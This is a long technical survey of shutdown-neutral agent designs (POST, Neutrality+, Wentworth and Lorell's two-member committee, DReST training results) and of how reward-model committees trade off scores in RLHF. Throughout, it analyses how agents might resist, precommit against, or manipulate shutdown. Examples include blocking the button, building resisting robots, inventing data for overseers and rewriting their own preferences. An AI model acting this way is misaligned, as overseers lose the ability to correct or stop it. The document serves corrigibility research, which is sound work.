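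The participant thought that anyone who proposes a safe way to build a powerful mind should have to show that it is safe, including when the proposal relies on preference gaps. Another reader replied that the claim "powerful agents are dangerous" may already assume complete preferences, and asked for the properties that make agents capable or dangerous to be stated separately.

A LessWrong post from May 2026 argues that much of this debate is misdirected, because even a perfect utility maximizer need not try to control the world. A utility function can cover an agent's actions and history as well as the state of the world. For example, a trading agent could get a utility of 1 for copying a profitable trader when the trade is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. This agent would maximize utility without ever breaking the law. Similarly, a chess engine that considers only legal moves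 can play far better than any human without trying to hack its opponent.

Bales's point that a suitable utility function can fit any behaviour also applies to the rules in this section. An agent that never settles for something worse than an option it turned down has no utility function over pizzas, but someone could write one over whole histories of offers and choices. The post concludes that the practical questions are which kinds of agent are easier to train, which ones people will want to deploy, and which will remain stable once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It suggests that training an unconstrained agent and then training another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules might roughly double the cost, which would be expensive but possible. The author is less confident about very advanced systems, where overseers may be unable to tell whether an agent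 is following its constraints.

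## What would a merger do to an agent meant to be neutral about shutdown?

Petersen's theorems show that an agent with gaps can avoid losses, but Thornley's proposal also requires that the agent not interfere with its own shutdown. Thornley calls the required pattern of preferences POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Under POST, the agent has a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths.

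One might expect such an agent to toss a coin between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice in its pure form. It is never certain when shutdown will come, so allowing and resisting are lotteries over the same lengths with different odds. (An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that, whatever it saw, and would bet against that length on any terms.)

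For such lotteries, POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality, the principle that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. Thornley compares the agent to someone who has won a free ice cream whose flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If they have no preference among the flavours, they won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin.

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on delaying its shutdown:

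| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown follows step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown follows step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whenever shutdown comes. Resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power, so Thornley expects neutral agents to almost never resist on purpose. They might still resist by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down.

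### A deal between two members

In discussion with Petersen, Wentworth modelled a simplified version of the proposal as a committee of two. The first member prefers any world where the button stays unpressed to any world where it is pressed. It ranks the unpressed worlds by how well the agent's work goes, and is indifferent among the pressed ones. The second member has the same preferences with pressed and unpressed swapped.

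Petersen pointed out that a full representation needs one committee member for every complete ranking consistent with the agent's preferences. With one pressed trajectory and two unpressed ones, one better than the other, there are five such rankings, because the pressed trajectory can rank above both, between them, below both, or level with either. Wentworth thought the full set unnecessary, because two members already reproduce the gaps in the agent's preferences.

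To see what the two members might trade, let each count what the agent achieves in its own kind of world and score the other kind as zero. There are two equally likely situations. In the first, people will press the button unless the agent interferes, and in the second they won't:

| Situation | Without interference | With interference | Unpressed member | Pressed member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pressed, worth 1 | Unpressed, worth 10 | +10 | −1 |
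| Second | Unpressed, worth 1 | Pressed, worth 10 | −1 | +10 |
| Average | | | +4.5 | +4.5 |

If the members vote after seeing which situation they are in, one of them vetoes interference each time, and the button works as its designers intended. If they instead sign a contract beforehand, each expects to gain 4.5 points, and the merged agent prevents the press in the first situation and causes it in the second.

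Petersen's larger committee would also accept the deal. The button is still pressed half the time, but both kinds of world are now worth 10 instead of 1, so every complete ranking that respects the agent's preferences favours the deal. A single agent with these gaps must also prefer the package, under the principle of Stochastic Dominance from the previous section.

*What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* describes a trade like the pizza contract, with a pressed outcome in anchovy's place between a poor unpressed outcome and a good one. The trade doesn't change how often the button is pressed overall, so one reader asked why anyone should mind. Another answered that people want the button so that they can choose when to press it. An agent that presses it when they don't want that, and blocks it when they do, has taken away that choice.

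### What the members count as a gain

Both members gain from the deal because each treats the other's worlds as worthless and so wants its own to be more likely. Neutrality corresponds to a different pair of members, each of which considers only how well things will go if its own kind of world comes about, not how likely that is. Suppose there is always a tiny chance that the button goes the other way, so that both of these conditional values are defined. In the first situation, an unpressed world is worth 10 and a pressed world 1, whether or not the agent interferes. Interference changes only the odds between them, so neither member gains. If interference also lowers the value of both kinds of world, both members object.

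That decides each push considered separately, once the agent knows the situation, but the members still gain from the contract. Without it, nearly all unpressed worlds arise in the second situation, where they are worth 1, but with it nearly all of them arise in the first, where they are worth 10. The same is true of the pressed worlds with the situations reversed, so each member expects to gain about 9 points by signing.

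The members lose interest in the contract only if each imagines, in both situations, that the button has been set from outside to that member's state. The unpressed and pressed members then both expect an average of 5.5, whatever the agent does to the button.

| What each member values | Interfering in the first situation, once it is known | Contract signed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements in its own worlds, with others scored zero | +10 and −1 | +4.5 each |
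| How well things go, given its own state of the button | 0 each | About +9 each |
| How well things go if its own state were imposed from outside | 0 each | 0 each |

### Neutrality+ as a completed committee

Neutrality by itself leaves many choices open. Thornley describes an agent that manages a user's money and can either earn $1 now or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so neutrality doesn't settle which to choose. An agent that picked at random in all such cases would be of little use.

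Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and a few more assumptions, including transitivity and a weak version of the independence axiom. The agent has an ordinary utility function for each length. It scores an option by adding up the option's expected utilities given each possible length, without weighting them by the probabilities of the lengths. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

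The sum makes sense only if a point of utility means the same for every length. To set this common scale, designers train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries, each with an even chance of early or late shutdown. One adds a dollar if shutdown is early, and the other adds a dollar if it is late. If designers want late dollars to count for more, they use different amounts in the two lotteries.

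Neutrality can be described as a veto rule for a committee whose members each judge outcomes given one shutdown date. If the members agree on weights, the result is Neutrality+, which ranks any two lotteries that cover the same finite set of trajectory lengths. Thornley expects all real choices to be of this kind, in which case the agent will have complete preferences over everything it can choose in deployment. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when it chooses between trajectories of different lengths. After training, they remain only between options it will never have to compare.

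A merger has thus already taken place, and the agent is still neutral in the paperclip example:

| Complete ranking | Score for allowing | Score for resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 | Resists |
| By Neutrality+ | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Allows |

Both rankings agree with the agent about trajectories of the same length. They differ in how they treat the probability of each length, and this determines whether the agent resists shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that gaps tend to disappear therefore does not settle whether Thornley's agents would be safe. Their safety depends more on which complete ranking replaces the gaps.

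According to Thornley, agents that follow Neutrality+ behave like expected-utility maximizers who are certain that they can't affect when shutdown comes, even if they know that they can. That makes them reckless. Suppose an agent can add $1 to the user's balance by honest work or $2 by theft, and will add another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft raises the chance of shutdown before then from 1% to 99%, so the expected balance falls from $100 to $3. The agent steals anyway, because for any given shutdown date, theft leaves the balance $1 higher. Thornley points out that such an agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft.

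#### Commitments made in advance

The contract about the button also arises in this setting. Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem in 2015 as managing the news, and Thornley adapts their example. A coin toss decides whether the agent can earn $3 or nothing at the third step. If it could earn $3, people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the $3 is available. Given early shutdown, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. Given late shutdown, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot raises the share of late-shutdown worlds in which the $3 is available. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing.

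Thornley argues that this is unlikely to be a serious problem in practice. If the agent hasn't bound itself before the toss, it won't resist afterwards, because it would then lose something by resisting and gain nothing at either date. Binding itself also takes resources, and if it takes any at all, Neutrality no longer requires the robot.

Neutrality+ can still favour it, because it lets a large gain at one date outweigh a small loss at another. If a dollar counts the same at both dates, the robot scores 5.33 against 4.5, so the agent builds it unless it costs more than about 42 cents. If good news were worth $300 instead of $3, the threshold would be about $42. In the earlier example with situations worth 1 and 10, the two members would each give up as many as 9 points for their contract. The exchange rate that makes the agent willing to invest also makes it willing to give something up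 for commitments about the button.

A commenter on Thornley's reply to Wentworth listed ways an agent could influence shutdown using few resources. The agent might have spare computing time and no better use for it. Inventing data for its overseers may take less effort than gathering real data, and leaving a faulty button broken may be easier than repairing it. The same commenter doubted that training could produce preferential gaps strong enough to make an agent refuse a tiny sacrifice in one kind of world for an enormous gain in another, though Neutrality+ doesn't require that refusal.

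An agent that prefers the robot before the toss but prefers not to resist after it violates the independence axiom, as Garrabrant's couple did when they chose a city. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes pumps against agents that violate independence, so Thornley considers whether neutral agents would rewrite their own preferences to escape them. An agent that did so might end up resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that rewriting would be difficult and use up resources, and that neutral agents would do it in whatever way used the fewest, which people would probably notice. The agents could also do almost as well as possible by making themselves shut down immediately after all but the very best news, which Thornley considers benign. But the danger lies in the few cases with the best news, because the agent would have arranged to keep running in those.

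A related difficulty is that an agent that resists and survives may take its survival as evidence of its own strength. If it therefore expects 10 paperclips in worlds where it resisted and survived, but only 3 in worlds where it allowed shutdown and survived, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice and Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of strength. The agent would therefore resist as little as it could, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

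### An agent built from bargaining members

Members who imagine the button's state as imposed from outside would not want the contract. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell build an agent out of two such members. The agent acts once, people either press the button or leave it unpressed, and the agent acts again. One member pursues the agent's ordinary goal and assumes that the button will stay unpressed whatever happens. The other pursues shutdown and assumes that the button will be pressed whatever happens. Wentworth and Lorell write these assumptions with the do() operator from causal theory, which sets a variable to a value and cuts its links to its normal causes. If the members don't agree on an action, the agent takes a default one. The members can negotiate and sign binding contracts.

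The shutdown member is certain that people will press the button, and the other member is certain that they won't, so each agrees to give the other full control of the agent if its own prediction turns out to be wrong. Until people have pressed the button or left it alone, the agent can only take actions that are at least as good as the default for both members, so the shutdown member would veto a successor that ignored the button. Neither member thinks the agent's actions can affect the button, so neither has a reason to tamper with it. Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of this last point, because outsiders with ordinary beliefs might offer the agent bets that make tampering worthwhile.

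The design depends on the kind of merger that *Why Not Subagents?* presented as a problem. A reader asked whether the members might also strike the deal about pressed and unpressed worlds. The answer was that each member sees the bet on the button as pure gain, so they make that bet first, and any further deal must look worthwhile once that bet is in place. Another commenter noted that the combined agent wouldn't satisfy the standard axioms. The reply was that the members should still merge into some kind of expected-utility maximizer, whose probability for a press would mostly reflect their bargaining power rather than the evidence. In Thornley's scheme, the weights on different trajectory lengths play the same role as that probability.

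In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader objected that both members could want the agent to keep the shutdown button unpressed. The reader imagined three equally likely outcomes. In the first, someone presses the button, and in the second nobody does, and both members get 0 in each case. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button, which is worth 6 to the ordinary member and −6 to the shutdown member. If the agent would then leave the button unpressed, the ordinary member expects 3 given no press, and the shutdown member expects 0 given a press. If the agent would press it, they expect 0 and −3, so both prefer that it leave the button unpressed. Wentworth and Lorell's members would not reason this way, because each treats the button's state as imposed from outside and unaffected by the agent's actions, rather than conditioning on it. The reader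 agreed that this answered the objection.

A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried to supply the bargaining procedure that Wentworth and Lorell had left open, and concluded that Nash's solution isn't enough. Wentworth replied that the main thing missing was the do() operations, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button. The table of situations fits this reply, because two members with ordinary expected utilities each gain 4.5 points from interfering. Any efficient bargain between them will therefore include interference or something better.

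#### Objections to the design

Because the members' suppositions are false, the agent will bet heavily that the button doesn't depend on whether a person presses it, and anyone who knows better can win its money. Adding a third member that uses accurate beliefs and cares only about winning the agent's internal bets might fix this, but nobody in the discussion could say whether it would bring back the incentive to tamper. Neutrality+ avoids this problem because it requires no false beliefs.

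The veto also lets each member block the others. One commenter expected members to demand an equal share of influence, whatever power the designers meant them to have, and to threaten to veto everything if refused. The shutdown member might be content if the agent did nothing. If the default action is to do nothing, the designers must find something this member likes better, or it will veto all useful work.

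Thornley asked whether the shutdown member would also veto investments that lose 1 point now and gain 10 at every later step, since it is sure that the later steps will never come. The reply was that this member has its own utility function, which may ignore those points.

Another commenter worried about the signal that carries the button's state to the agent. If the members are certain of the button's state but unsure of the signal, they might tamper with the signal. If they are certain of the signal, they might build copies of the agent without the part that receives it. The reply was that each member is certain an accurate reading will favour it, so both want an accurate reading and would make sure the copies got one too.

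*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* acknowledges that the design offers little protection. The agent isn't motivated to keep the button working or its operators alive, and if its ordinary work would kill them, neither member would object for that reason. The design also assumes that the members share the operators' idea of what counts as pressing the button, and that neither can escape the negotiation and act alone.

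Earlier researchers had used the do() operator for this problem without dividing the agent into members. A commenter pointed to Koen Holtman's 2019 design, which adds correction terms to a single agent's utility function. Wentworth objected that before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent acts as though it will pursue its ordinary goal forever, so it would prefer to build successors that ignore the button. The commenter disagreed, citing Holtman's proof and a simulation in which the agent doesn't build them. They agreed on a small test case but did not settle the matter in that exchange. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the shutdown member's veto is meant to prevent such successors.

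### Training language models to be neutral

Thornley's is the only design in this section that researchers have tried on language models. Cullen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The model meets the same problem 32 times in a row. Each time, it chooses a trajectory length and earns a share of the points available for that length. Its reward is that share multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that is raised to a power. The power is the number of earlier choices of that length minus the number an even split would give.

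With a constant of 0.9 and two trajectory lengths, a model that has picked the long trajectory ten times in a row has picked it five more times than an even split would allow. If it picks long again, it gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59, times the usual reward, and if it picks short, it gets 1.69 times. The model gets the most reward by choosing each length equally often and taking the best trajectory of whichever length it chose.

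The training set had 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option of each length. On 500 new prompts from unfamiliar kinds of task, both trained models nearly always avoided the bad options. Llama had given the longer options an average probability of 0.789 before training, but afterward both it and Qwen split their choices almost evenly between lengths.

Training of this kind rewards POST directly. To test whether Neutrality follows, Cullen and colleagues wrote another 500 prompts with uncertain shutdown dates. In each, the model could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible shutdown date. As in the paperclip example, this always raised the expected score, so the prompts separate a model that chooses by expected score from a neutral one.

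| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The models had seen no uncertain dates in training, so this is generalization in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts. But under that theory a neutral agent never gives anything up to interfere with shutdown, and the trained Qwen still does so with probability 0.30. A system that always took its most likely option would almost never interfere. One that sampled from its probabilities, as language models often do, would be about 97% likely to interfere at least once in ten independent chances.

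Three controls of 200 prompts each tested whether the models had simply learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised the score given each date, was close to indifferent when it carried no penalty, and leaned against it when it lowered both kinds of score. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised the score given each date.

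By the standard of Neutrality, Llama has overgeneralized. But an agreement made in advance to push the button both ways also raises the score given each state of the button. An agent with Qwen's habits would have reason to accept such an agreement if it found one, while an agent with Llama's habits might decline it. Llama's disposition could therefore be safer here, even though it fits the theory less well.

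None of the prompts gave the models a chance to look for such agreements, build successors or change their own preferences. The models picked from labelled options, and Cullen and colleagues read off the probability of each. The models had no further training after DReST, so the experiments can't show whether neutrality would last through long training for something else. On the main test prompts, influencing shutdown always raises the expected score, so further training that rewarded only the total score on tasks like these would push the models back towards influencing shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to try the method on agents that use computers, websites and command lines, where a model would have more ways to affect its own shutdown than choosing a labelled option.

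## Do reward models in a committee have any way to trade?

Developers build something close to a committee when they train a language model against several learned scorers. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another wins the comparison about 73% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the language model to raise its average score over many prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline, in which the reward model stays frozen during this last stage. The objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the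 reward model is only an approximation and training too hard for its score makes the answers worse.

The reward models in a committee may measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or they may all measure the same quality as a safeguard against error. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, note that measuring different qualities separately gives a more detailed picture of the language model's behaviour, and that developers can replace one reward model without touching the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds, so that if one copy overrates an answer, the others may not. When copies disagree, at least one must be wrong, but a disagreement between models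 that measure different qualities may reflect a real trade-off.

### Five ways to combine scores

Let r₁ to rₖ be the scores that k reward models give to one answer. Coste and colleagues use the first three rules below:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k |
| Worst case | min(r₁, …, rₖ) |
| Mean minus disagreement | mean − w × variance of r₁, …, rₖ |
| Constrained optimization | Maximize the average of r₁ while keeping the average of every other rᵢ at or above a floor cᵢ |
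| Unanimous improvement | Accept an answer only if every rᵢ is at least as high as for a reference answer, and some rᵢ is higher |

Suppose there are two scorers, and the language model can give a reference answer or one of three alternatives:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus disagreement (w = 1) | Unanimous improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | – |
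| A | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.59 | No |
| B | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.59 | No |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |

The mean favours A and B, and the worst case favours C. With a penalty for disagreement, C scores highest once w exceeds 0.8.

### Which rules leave preference gaps

The mean, the worst case and the penalized mean each give every answer a single number, so they rank any two answers or tie them. A committee that uses one of them has complete preferences from the start, and its members have nothing to trade. The designer set the terms of exchange by choosing the formula, sometimes without intending to. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes this point about rubrics, which are checklists a language model uses to score an answer criterion by criterion. The paper observes that satisfying a criterion can raise its score more for some criteria than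 for others, so criteria with the same weight may still differ in influence.

A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points elsewhere, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. To prevent this, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a gate that gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. A simple gate that fails any answer with a score below 0.5 would give A and B zero and leave C on top. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a stricter arrangement, in which a lower-priority score matters only when the higher-priority ones tie. Under either the gate or the priority order, any two answers are ranked or tied, so a committee can refuse to trade one score for another and still have complete preferences.

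Only unanimous improvement leaves some pairs of responses unranked. It doesn't rank A against the reference, since A is better on one score and worse on the other. If the model starts with A, it should switch under the gate, which ranks the reference above A. Under unanimous improvement, it keeps A, because switching would lower the first score from 0.9 to 0.5.

These gaps are easy to lose in training. If developers reward unanimous improvements with 1 and everything else with 0, each gap becomes a tie. To keep the gap, they have to leave unranked answers out of the comparison. *CUARewardBench* (2025) does this for a group of reward models that evaluate computer-using agents, recording a verdict only when all of them agree.

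*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. It samples several answers to a prompt and, following earlier work, sets aside any answer that is above the group's average on one score and below it on another. It then takes pairs that include a set-aside answer, and in which one answer is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, as extra training signals. In the example, the four answers average 0.6 on both scores, so A and B are set aside. Neither beats or loses to any other answer on both scores, so training neither favors nor penalizes them.

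This only partly preserves the gap. If an answer beats the group's average on both scores, the method adds its two leads, so a large lead on one score can make up for a small lead on the other. The filter's decisions also depend on the comparison group. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the group from 4 answers to 64, the decision changed for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three.

Gaps in people's preferences often disappear before anyone combines scores. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual way of fitting reward models assumes people can always state a preference or indifference. Developers commonly discard pairs that people can't rank. Drago and colleagues instead let people label a pair "incomparable", as distinct from "equal", and fit one score per objective. They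 prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex training loss, so fitting may settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

A single reward model fitted to several standards can even score an answer above one that is better by all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as "prefer the less toxic answer", as a voter. They build on an earlier result that the best-fitting linear reward model can score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. David and John would both refuse to sign a contract that did this.

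### Averages let the optimizer trade

A frozen reward model can't bargain because it is a fixed function that maps a prompt and an answer to a number. It has no memory of earlier answers and no veto it could promise to give up. John can accept anchovy tonight because he expects pepperoni in return, but the second scorer gives A a score of 0.4 no matter how many good answers came before.

The training algorithm can make the exchange for the scorers, because it works with averages over many answers. Suppose developers require only that each average score stay at or above the reference's 0.5:

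| What the model does | Average scores | Veto on each answer | Floor on averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives C | (0.60, 0.60) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Always gives A | (0.90, 0.40) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gives A and B equally often | (0.65, 0.65) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Gives A 80% of the time and B 20% | (0.80, 0.50) | Blocked | Allowed |

The even mix makes the same exchange that a contract would. The first score is lower than the reference's whenever the model gives B, and the second is lower whenever it gives A, but both averages are higher than with C. In the pizza contract, David and John drew once and then kept a fixed ranking, whereas the language model draws again for every answer.

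If developers set the algorithm to maximize the first average subject to the floor on the second, it selects the 80/20 mix. The second average is then no higher than the reference's, much as the agents in Christoffersen's experiments gained nothing when another agent proposed the contract.

Whether the exchange happens can depend on whether developers average the scores or take the minimum first. If they average each model's scores and then take the lower average, the even mix is worth 0.65 and beats C. If they first take the lower score for each answer, as Coste and colleagues do, and then average, the mix is worth 0.4 and loses even to the reference.

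The same kind of exchange can happen across prompts, and Peng and colleagues show why that can be dangerous. They consider a limit on the average cost of a model's answers, where a positive cost means an answer is unsafe. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes despite the unsafe answer. They call this "safety compensation". One model they used had an acceptable average cost even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. They fix this by counting every negative cost as zero, which raises the average in the example to 2.5, so the model fails.

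Limits on average cost remain popular because a limit on every answer is hard to enforce. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the average cost on the grounds that enforcing the limit for each answer would require optimizing the worst violation, which makes training brittle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two alternatives to a plain average, one that requires high confidence that the model is safe and one that restricts the whole distribution of costs.

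### From floors to weights

The best policy under a floor on an average score also maximizes some weighted sum of the average scores. Let P(c) be the highest average first score that a policy can reach while keeping the average second score at or above c. In the example, P(c) = 1.3 − c for any floor c between 0.4 and 0.9, because the average scores of any mixture of A and B add up to 1.3.

The argument has three steps:

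1. Take the best policies for two different floors, and toss a coin to decide which to follow. Both average scores then fall halfway between those of the two policies. The graph of P therefore can't sag below the straight line between any two of its points.
2. A graph of this shape has a straight line that touches it at c and never passes below it. Call the line's slope −λ. Raising the floor can't improve the first score, so λ is at least zero.
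3. Any policy with average scores (a, b) satisfies a ≤ P(b) ≤ P(c) − λ(b − c), and therefore a + λb ≤ P(c) + λc. The constrained optimum has a = P(c) and b ≥ c, so it reaches this limit. It therefore maximizes r₁ + λr₂ on average.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the floor. The argument assumes that some policy scores strictly above the floor, since otherwise the line in step 2 might be vertical. The argument is the earlier result about the Pareto frontier, with the weight now read off as the slope. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies floors while a model is generating its answer, describes the multiplier as how sensitive the main score is to a change in the floor. In the example λ is 1, so raising the second score's floor by 0.01 lowers the first score by 0.01.

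Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the result for agents that make long sequences of decisions. They average how often each policy takes each action in each situation, since averaging the policies move by move wouldn't work when each move changes the situations that follow. They show that this average always corresponds to some policy, so floors and weights trace out the same Pareto frontier. A neural network can't represent every policy exactly, but the resulting loss is small if the network is flexible enough.

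The merged committee from the pizza example also maximizes a weighted sum, but its weights come from a bargain, while here they come from the floors and the answers the model can produce. If the model learns a new kind of answer, the weights can change even if neither scorer does. Moskovitz and colleagues also consider targets, which require a score to equal a set value. Targets can rule out a change that improves both scores. If the second score's target is 0.5, for example, the model cannot move from the reference to C.

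### When the weights keep moving

Knowing the right weight isn't always enough to find the right policy. At λ = 1, A and B both score 1.3, so maximizing the weighted sum doesn't require the model to give A 80% of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. From the third region it can go to either of the others, and from those it can stay put or return. Suppose time in the third region is worth 1 and time in each of the other two is worth the same weight. If that weight is above 1, the robot stays in one of the two regions forever. If it is below 1, the robot spends half its time in the third region, which leaves too little for the other two. If it is exactly 1, every policy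 is equally good and the robot has no reason to meet the requirements. Unequal weights make it neglect one of the regions.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by having the weights keep adjusting while the robot works. A region's weight rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent enough. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements over the long run and does nearly as well as possible, even though no single setting of the weights would produce that behaviour.

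Language model training can swing in a similar way. *Safe RLHF* (2023) alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the reward and λ/(1 + λ) on the safety cost. In the four-answer example, when λ is slightly below 1, the model learns to give only A. The second score then falls below its floor, so λ rises above 1 and the model switches to B. The floor holds on average over training, but developers deploy the model from the last step, which may always give A. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces these swings by predicting the next update and correcting for it. It proves that the last step then converges to the optimum when the model can represent any distribution of answers, and comes close to it otherwise.

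Adjusting the weights can also make a committee look as if it has preference gaps. Suppose A improves slightly, to (0.91, 0.41). With λ fixed at 1, the improved A beats B and the model always chooses it, as expected if it was indifferent before. But if training adjusts λ to maintain the floor, λ rises to about 1.04 and the model still mixes the two answers, giving A 82% of the time. An observer applying the sweetening test would conclude that there was a gap between A and B, although the model maximizes a weighted sum at each stage.

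#### Staying close to the starting model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model removes these ties. With this penalty, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give an exact formula for the best policy:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp((r₁ + λr₂) / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives each of the four answers 25% of the time and β is 0.1. If developers maximize the first score with a floor of 0.5 on the second, λ settles at about 0.68. The model then gives A 69.9% of the time, B 14.1%, C 13.5% and the reference 2.5%, averaging about 0.78 on the first score and 0.50 on the second. A smaller β brings the result closer to the 80/20 mix.

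Huang and colleagues use the formula to find λ from a stored set of scores before training, then train the model once on the single reward r₁ + λr₂. The rewards are therefore merged before the language model changes. The trained model isn't quite an expected-utility maximizer, though, because the penalty makes it prefer some mixtures of answers to every answer they contain, as Garrabrant's fair-minded couple can.

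### Gradient descent as the designer

Reward-model training resembles the case Wentworth and Lorell suggested, in which gradient descent completes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The reward models score one answer at a time, and the optimizer makes the trades that require information about many answers.

The comparison only partly supports their remark. Gradient descent exchanges one score for another because developers gave it an objective that allows this, and it could not do so if they vetoed individual answers instead. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also concerns gaps in the agent's preferences, while the gaps here are in the training target. A model trained on a complete ranking could still have gaps in its own choices, and a model trained on an incomplete one might fill them. The DReST method uses gradient descent to create a gap by rewarding a model for choosing different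 trajectory lengths equally often.

### Scorers that change and judges that talk

Developers sometimes keep training the scorers. In *Cooper* (2025), the reward model is trained alongside the language model, using rule-based checks that are very reliable when they mark an answer as correct. This can undo an exchange that was attractive under the old scores. Suppose retraining shows that the first scorer had overrated A, and A's scores fall from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4). An even mix of A and B now scores only (0.5, 0.65), and a model that maximizes the first score does best by always giving C.

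A reward model still doesn't bargain after retraining, because its updates make it more accurate and it gains nothing when the language model gives answers that it scores highly. Retraining also changes its scores, so developers need to recalculate the committee's weights each time. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains in each round.

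Language models that act as judges are the only scorers in common use that could negotiate, because they can read one another's reasoning and make offers in words. A helpfulness judge could agree to approve cautious answers to medical questions if a safety judge approves detailed answers to questions about chemistry. Each judge would have a reason to make this deal only if it had a stake in the overall result, not just an instruction to rate the answer in front of it. Each would also need some record of whether the other kept the agreement.

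When judges talk without such stakes, they influence one another instead of trading. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) had judges debate their verdicts and found that their biases rose sharply after the first round and stayed high in later ones. Judges may also have less to trade when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language-model judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If judges nearly always agree, giving each one a veto would block few answers that a single judge would pass, so it would leave few gaps in the committee's preferences.

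Judges with real stakes might not bargain well either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents got less value from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and that they broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Forbidding this in the prompt made them more reliable but often substantially reduced the value they got. Developers who want the gains from trade between judges can get them more simply by averaging the judges' scores and letting the optimizer make the tradeoffs. To prevent such trades, they have to apply the veto to each answer and also keep the judges from making deals about future answers.

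## What happens to reward-model committees under heavy optimization?

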